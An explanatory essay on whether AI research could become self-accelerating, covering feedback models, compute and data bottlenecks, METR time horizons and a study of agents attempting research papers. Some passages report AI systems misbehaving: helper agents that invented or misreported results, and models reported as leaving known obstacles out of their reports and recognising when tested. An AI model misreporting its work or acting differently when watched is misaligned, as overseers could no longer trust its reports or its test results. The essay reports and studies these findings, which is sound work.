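Cunningham and colleagues worked out a general version of this condition. In their basic model, the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces more efficient algorithms. The process accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is *r*. The second is the percentage increase in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and the third is the percentage increase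 in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

They assumed that *r* is 1 and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute has typically added about 4.5 points. For the process to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

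The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below 15 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI to engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would be only 9 percent a point, and 15 percent would have required more than a ninefold gain. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

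That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent a point to about 9, almost exactly what the survey implies. If they improve tenfold, it falls to about 7, and the process would already be sustaining itself. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithms are also improving faster to match, this lowers *r* and raises the threshold. Two of the economists wrote in a July 2026 note for METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, that their estimates were very loose and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

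An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55 percent of the original, and eliminating it would cut the total only to 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, for example in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. Similarly, AI might become much better at optimising code but not at most other work.

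Most estimates of *r* are also based on human researchers, and AI agents may run out of ideas sooner. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors were still finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1 percent. This was one run on one task, but if it is typical, running twice as many copies of the same agent would add much less than twice the research effort, and these estimates of *r* would overstate how quickly the laboratory could improve.

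Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so progress could accelerate even if research alone would not sustain the acceleration. This feedback is slower because it involves building things.

### Crossing the line without noticing

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition by following one small improvement through successive rounds of development. Suppose a better model could make research 10 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost in review, testing and training before the next model appears, and the advance makes further progress 4 percent harder. Dividing the remaining 5 percent gain by 4 percent gives a reproduction number of 1.25, so the effect of the improvement grows from round to round. If further progress became 6 percent harder, the number would be 0.83 and the effect would fade. In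 the imaginary laboratory, where AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, the reproduction number is simply *r*.

The reproduction number, like the *k* of Fermi's pile, can pass 1 without any visible change. Burtsev shows that the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most this number in each development cycle. At 1.1, with six-month cycles, the effect would take more than three and a half years to double. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress whether the number is above or below 1, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that a company has passed it.

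Burtsev also assumes that the difficulty of research grows without bound as AI approaches the limit of what current methods allow, so the number eventually falls below 1 again. A new method could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. He simulated five cases that differ only in how strongly AI helps with AI research, placing human-level AI halfway to the limit and far more capable AI 80 percent of the way there. The peak values below follow from his equations.

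| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the moderate case, the reproduction number barely rises above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches the human level, yet the wait for human-level AI falls by almost half and the next stage shrinks from 72 years to 12. Even feedback that never comes close to the threshold brings far more capable AI forward by about 22 years. None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so he chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour.

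He also extends the model to several companies that learn from one another. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 on its own and gains 0.25 from each of the other two. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the industry accelerates even though no company could alone. Hanson expected something close to this, with many groups speeding up together.

The two papers ask for similar data. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, and how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. The best way to find out how far staff and computing power can replace each other would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of each. Since that is expensive, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing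 power, or both. Burtsev wants to know how much of each gain reaches the next model, how long that takes, how quickly research is getting harder and how far improvements spread between companies. Published benchmark scores aren't enough to answer these questions, because a company can raise its scores by spending more even when each improvement contributes less to the next.

### Where the curve flattens

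Every known feedback loop has eventually slowed down, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that AI's will too. In its first example, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets invests $5 million in research and finds a process that is 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the savings can't finance an ever-growing research programme. Other loops do accelerate for a time. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. Plotted over time, such growth forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens.

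The first half of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so the early part doesn't show where the curve will level off. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly warns that when self-improving programs produce several generations of better improvers, this doesn't show that the acceleration will last. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that AI will follow a series of S-curves, with new ideas starting new curves. It recommends tracking whether abilities improve faster than research spending grows, which amounts to keeping a running estimate of *r*.

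The S-curve argument makes a persuasive case that progress will eventually level off, but it doesn't establish at what level. An invasive species stops spreading once it has covered all the available territory, and by then it may have replaced most of what lived there. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must fall to zero at the physical limits, where no amount of research would help. But they see no reason to think the first AI that can do all AI research will be close to those limits, since humans are probably just the first animals clever enough for science rather than the cleverest possible.

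Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much AI can still improve. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning. The paper assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which suggests software could become at least 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Software might then surpass the brain, which learns from poor data and has to fit inside a skull, so the paper allows for a further gain of 10,000 to 10 billion times. Its middle estimate for the total software gain is a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings. Chips might separately become about a million times as energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

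The trillionfold figure is very uncertain. If the first AI that could do all AI research took only 10²⁶ operations to train, the gap between it and the brain would be a factor of 100, and the whole range would fall by a factor of a thousand. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson said he had asked various people how far software might improve beyond the brain and then had others review the answers. He called the results especially speculative. Physical limits are also a poor guide to when *r* will drop below 1, since researchers could run out of good ideas long before software reaches those limits.

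Even a much lower ceiling would leave room for a large rise. A billionfold gain is about 30 doublings, and a thousandfold gain is about ten. In the example with *r* equal to 2, software becomes a hundred times as efficient in 37 months, so people in the first three years would have little chance of telling whether the limit was a billionfold gain or a trillionfold one.

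## Could computing power, data or the remaining human work hold the process back?

A high *r* speeds up progress only if research effort keeps growing as the software improves. That growth could stall if people still have to do part of the work, if a laboratory lacks the computing power to test all its ideas, or if the models run short of training data.

### The last human tasks

Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and AI learns to do half of the work instantly. The team still needs 50 days for the other half, so the project goes twice as fast. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes people as long as before, the speedup is 1/(1 − *f*). This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much faster a program can run on more processors.

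| Share of the work AI does instantly | Days left for people | Speedup | Gain in pace from automating one more percent of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 11% |
| 98% | 2 | 50 | 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | No limit |

Early automation therefore does little to speed up research. If coding takes up 30 percent of researchers' time, an AI that does all of it makes research only 1.4 times as fast. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster than before.

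The same arithmetic can produce an obvious jump at the end of automation, even when the last step automates no more work than the first, as in the earlier example of ten equal stages of research.

There is no jump if AI keeps taking over a fraction of the remaining work. If the share that only humans can do halves each year, the pace doubles each year, and people always have some work left. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models automation this way, with each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinking the human-only share by a fixed percentage. This pattern seems more realistic if the last tasks are also the hardest, unless AI lacks a single ability that all of them need.

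The formula also assumes that people can move to whatever work remains. If only three senior researchers can decide which experiments are worth running, automating everyone else's coding doesn't help those three decide faster. They may even decide more slowly, because AI gives them more results to read.

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, expects such problems to turn recursive self-improvement into "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to AI development but friction uses up much of the gain. A researcher who directs three or four agents gets far more done than one working alone. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

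Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of agents, a laboratory would need a hundred times as many agents to go ten times as fast. Estimates of *r* from human research already include some duplication of ideas among researchers, but identical copies may duplicate one another's ideas far more.

*Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) accepts that designing and running experiments may soon become ten times as fast, but doesn't expect the same of forming hypotheses and building intuition. That speedup alone would make the whole research cycle 1.8 times as fast if experiments take up half of it, and 5.3 times as fast if they take up 90 percent.

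Lambert's argument is convincing while people make the decisions, because a person has to understand the results before choosing what to do next. It stops being convincing once AI can choose well, and researchers disagree about when that will be. Lambert's post lists forecasts of when AI will make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects this in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expects it to take five to ten years, because people will still have to absorb information and pick the next experiment.

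### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

A laboratory that had automated all its human work would still need computers to test its ideas. More careful thought can save some experiments, for instance by ruling out a bad idea in advance or finding a smaller test that answers the same question. But the laboratory would eventually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If companies then use 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2, and if they use only 0.5 percent more, it is 0.5.

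The important threshold is 1. Above it, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can always speed up by adding more labour, although each addition helps less than the last. Below it, the chips set a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed. In a common version of the model, research effort is (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *C* is experiment compute, *L* is labour, σ is the elasticity and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, effort rises as follows. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, effort is the square root of *C* times *L*.)

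| Research labour | Effort if elasticity is 0.5 | Effort if elasticity is 1 | Effort if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 times | 32 times | 266 times |

At 0.5, even a million AI researchers for every human one could not quite double the pace of research. The first AI to outperform every human researcher might then seem unimpressive, however capable it was, because the laboratory would already be short of chips.

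*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. For every 1 percent fall in its relative price, the companies' research compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

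But AI companies want to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

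Better algorithms don't remove this limit. They make a large experiment more informative, but they also make the best model more capable, so a company with fixed hardware can still run only the same number of experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, better software can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that a fixed staff of human researchers would cause one too. They consider that fairly implausible.

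Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and little direct data on research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error would not affect the result, but when estimates for one company in one year differ this much, it is hard to trust a constant ratio for a whole decade.

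The first estimate was also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute. When they changed the method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both later wrote with Cunningham, calls their findings inconclusive.

If the elasticity were slightly below the threshold of 1, a laboratory would still speed up a great deal before it noticed a limit. In the model above, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the starting pace, which is 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5, 8 times at 0.75 and 512 times at 0.9. Getting close to the higher ceilings takes a huge amount of labour. At 0.9, a thousand times as much labour raises the pace only about 17-fold.

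Some forecasters assume an elasticity of 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour then makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Adding labour can speed up progress without limit, but if experiment compute is fixed, *r* has to exceed about 1.8, instead of 1, for progress to keep accelerating.

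AI could loosen the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a company could run a thousand times as many. But the limit would return after this one gain unless AI kept getting better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

Some ideas also show their value only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A technique called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network at a time, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only in small models might reject it. Davidson agrees that such ideas make an explosion less likely, since part of what looks like better software comes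 from more hardware. He thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

### What Anthropic uses its chips for

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still regards compute as possibly the most important resource for AI research.

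Both statements can be true if chips matter mainly because researchers use them to find better algorithms. If OpenAI's split between experiments and final runs is typical, a company that needed no compute to train its final models would have only about 11 percent more for experiments. Kaplan's account is therefore good evidence against the idea that progress requires ever larger training runs, but we can't infer from it how much faster a company could find algorithms with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips.

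Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if labour can't replace experiments at all, research can speed up as long as companies don't use all the new chips to train bigger models. Chip growth would then determine how quickly research speeds up, and a better AI researcher would add little. That growth depends on spending, which can't keep rising several times faster than the economy that pays for it.

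### Data and the length of a training run

Training data could hold the process back, because people write good text more slowly than companies enlarge their models. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". They think some of this progress, such as filtering bad pages out of the training text, probably happens only once. Data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, because companies can commission it.

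invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes a $10 billion industry that does this. A data company hires, for example, an expert in corporate buyouts to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets, a task and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments and let their models practise in them. AI agents can now speed up the work of making the environments, starting with the interview of the expert.

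This does much to ease the shortage of data for tasks that an expert can describe and mark. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer itself, so AI can generate practice problems almost without limit. This approach helps much less with a three-year research programme, because each attempt takes three years to produce one result. Cunningham and colleagues expect easily checked work to speed up first. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage everywhere.

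Long training runs limit how many rounds of improvement fit into a year. If every round needs a 100-day run, fewer than four fit. But a laboratory that doubled its models' efficiency in each round would still make them about twelve times as efficient in a year. It could also use some of the gain to shorten the runs, because an algorithm four times as efficient trains the same model on the same chips in 25 days.

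Many improvements don't require repeating pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. These three successive models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, which had done better in pretraining, scored 137. The test conditions varied, so small differences mean little, but later training clearly added a lot. Changes to a harness take effect even sooner.

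### Work without a clear score

Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, improved one number, while the people who build a leading model have to improve many abilities without making others worse. Lambert attributes more than 90 percent of the difficulty of the later training stages to the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a field devoted to automating the design of models, caused excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

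Some evidence suggests that a single measure can improve faster than AI models do overall. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in the models' measured abilities has not sped up nearly as much. Researchers don't agree on the reason, and AI may not have caused the faster fall. But a laboratory that judged its progress by pretraining loss alone would overestimate it.

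The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a different lesson from AI's success at tasks with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. After considering what that success implied for AI research, he now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

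How far Patel's inference holds depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. It can time a faster routine in seconds, but it may need a large training run to find out whether a new kind of network is better. Many research decisions that seem to have no score do have one, but measuring it takes a lot of compute, so they are hard to judge partly because compute is short. Only people can answer other questions, such as whether they find a model more useful at work, though a company with millions of users can get those answers within days of a release.

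Narayanan thinks that some human work will always remain. He argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He expects that even complete automation of tasks would not cause an abrupt change in most office jobs. He is probably right about the next few years, but it is doubtful that this work will always be left to people. Language models have already learned from examples to do many things that nobody knows how to specify, such as writing a tactful letter.

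### Which limits would last?

A limit can hold AI back indefinitely only if better AI doesn't loosen it, and better AI loosens the limits on computing power, data and human work. More efficient algorithms shorten training runs and reduce the computing power needed for large tests, while more capable agents need less supervision and can produce much of their own practice material. These limits could still delay an acceleration by years, or keep it to a few kinds of work at first.

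Chips are different because a laboratory can't produce more of them itself. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a fixed supply of chips would stop AI research from accelerating, although research would continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so the company has probably not reached any such limit yet. AI could eventually help to design chips and build factories, but this would take years to increase the supply.

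People could also slow the process on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only after they became better at understanding and monitoring their models. In reply, Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

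Amdahl's law applies to deliberate limits too. If the checks that people insist on doing themselves make up 2 percent of the original work, research can become at most 50 times as fast, however good the AI becomes. If people must also spend a month approving each new model before it can work on the next, there can be at most twelve rounds a year.

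## How do today's systems compare with human experts at AI research?

How long people remain a bottleneck depends on which parts of AI research they still do better than AI. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model would learn more from fewer, better-written pages. She has to decide whether the question is worth her time, design a fair comparison, write the code, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Today's leading agents are strong at writing and running the code, and weaker at the earlier and later steps.

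| Stage | How leading agents compare with experts in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Little evidence, because people still choose most of them |
| Designing an experiment | Sensible first ideas, but tests too small or artificial to settle the question |
| Writing the code | At or above expert level on many tasks that a program can score |
| Running it | Able to manage hundreds of experiments with almost no help |
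| Reading the result | Good at spotting flaws, poor at judging which ones matter |
| Deciding what to do next | Weak, especially when the first idea has failed |

### Writing and running the code

In 2024 METR's RE-Bench gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems. The agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had more time.

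Agents have since done well on much larger jobs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects in which agents beat expert results, for example at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In another of these projects, Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over ways to train NanoGPT and reported beating its human baseline. METR's agent had run out of improvements on the same small model after spending a few thousand dollars. The outcomes may differ because Prime Intellect searched more widely, or because it had different human results to beat.

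A program could score every attempt in these projects, including the one on training stronger models with weaker ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls that project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, open-ended. Nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, but people had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

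### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it indicates how difficult the task is. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and defines each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours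 17 minutes. Of the tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gives horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The eightfold increase between the last two models took about a year, which is a doubling about every four months.

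In May 2026 METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two full working days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Companies have released stronger models since then, and the best systems probably have horizons well beyond 16 hours.

Long tasks are hard to measure partly because someone has to pay an expert to spend days on each one. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. A very capable model also fails too few tasks to show where its limit lies. If a model succeeds at 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 70 percent of eight-hour tasks, a curve of the kind METR uses, extended through those two points, falls to 50 percent success at about 24 hours. If the model had instead succeeded at 75 percent of the eight-hour tasks, a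 difference of one or two tasks in a set of 31, the curve would fall to 50 percent at about 113 hours.

The recent speed-up may therefore be partly noise. Readers of the forum post pointed out that time horizons at 80 percent reliability had risen less sharply than those at 50 percent, and that some METR staff suspected the latest figures were too high.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced team member might need much less time for the same job. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace two days of a senior researcher's work.

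### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research that no program can score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

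An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, trying to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for graphics chips, and full web access. It could also start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personas paper got a 2 and the other paper got a 1.

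The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a workshop. But conference reviews are very inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. Reviewers are also much easier to fool than an expert who has spent months on the same question, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes.

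The agents in the study did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired a fault that kept crashing four rented machines. People stepped in only to work around a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the researchers' eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

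The experiments were poor. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples and abandoned them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

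The agents didn't hide these failures, but they misjudged how much their negative results proved. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to make the final papers look better. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

### When the first idea fails

The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, such as the hand-picked examples. But the AI reviewers listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, the replacement was narrower and duller.

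Neither agent started over, although each had spent less than half of its language model budget and its own reviewer never recommended accepting the paper. At one point an agent declared its work finished with seven hours left, when a person might have tried something else. An agent can reread and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't seem to take that into account when planning.

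Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex. This agent found real data, a clear improvement. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It too failed to produce anything new enough to publish.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. More importantly for the comparison with experts, no expert attempted either question in six days. The original authors had taken months, and most researchers would struggle to produce a conference paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much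 of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected to their choices, not to the amount of work. This is a good reason to doubt that another week would have helped, but we still don't know how well a person would have done under the same conditions.

The tested models are no longer the best. Even at the time, the public version of one stronger model, Claude Fable 5, was not a fair test of what Anthropic could do internally, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues planned further experiments with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have overcome some of these weaknesses. Testing this will require new questions, because the answer in the personas paper is now public.

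The researchers did give Fable 5 one job close to self-improvement, which was to fix the harness using the logs of their trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to solve the main problems. AIDE², which did improve a harness, tested every rewrite on a range of tasks before keeping it. Its success may therefore have come more from this human-built test than from the model's judgement about which changes were good.

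### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude leads 26 percent of the company's model research and development (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude may still do much of the work in the other 74 percent.

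That figure is compatible with the failures of Opus 4.8, because a company can give Claude a well-chosen task, check the result and discard bad work, whereas the agents in the study had to recognize their own bad work. The significance of the 26 percent also depends on which tasks it includes. Tuning a hundred settings and deciding what the next model should be able to do might each count as one task, but they are not equally important to progress.

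Anthropic found a similar division of labour among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Claude also does more work per instruction when the user knows the field well. The users work in many occupations, so this is only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in the same month as Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's definition, as ABC News reports it, covers well-defined research that people direct, including jobs that an experienced person would need several days to finish. The agents in the August study had about that long, but they failed mainly where the work was not well-defined and they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

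OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, states that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not meet it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these thresholds, a model meets High if its effect is like giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires AI that can carry out AI research without people.

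By that definition, a model can rate High and still be a poor independent researcher. The agents in the study did well at engineering, which is very useful to someone who already knows which experiments to run. The rating is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can help with research, but it doesn't mean that the model can do what the best researchers do.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting the result plainly, but also points to other findings in the system card. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In research, that could mean reporting that a method works without mentioning that half of the test data failed to load. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to its behaviour at work.

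### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics gives a better idea of how far AI can go when it doesn't have to judge whether its own answers are right. In November 2026 Mowshowitz noted a new proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Finding a proof of that size requires many decisions about which intermediate results to aim for and when to give up on an approach. The agents in the August study were bad at such decisions. The proof shows that AI can help to make them well in at least one field, but Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also did not have to work out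 that the problem was worth solving, because mathematicians had agreed on that for well over a century.

Choosing a direction in AI research is partly the same kind of problem. The main difference is how long it takes, and how much it costs, to test a choice. Good judgement saves the most time when tests are slow and expensive. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. If a test takes a minute, a program that picks ideas at random will usually find a good one within a few hours. If each test is a week-long training run and the laboratory can do ten at once, the same program will need about ten weeks on average, while a researcher whose ideas work one time in ten will need one or two weeks.

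Developers could try to teach a model this judgement using questions with known answers, such as which of two ideas from past research worked better. *rTaste* (2026) is one attempt to evaluate agents' judgement at the early stage of research. A model trained on past results might still be poor at judging ideas unlike any that people have tried, which is where a laboratory most needs good judgement.

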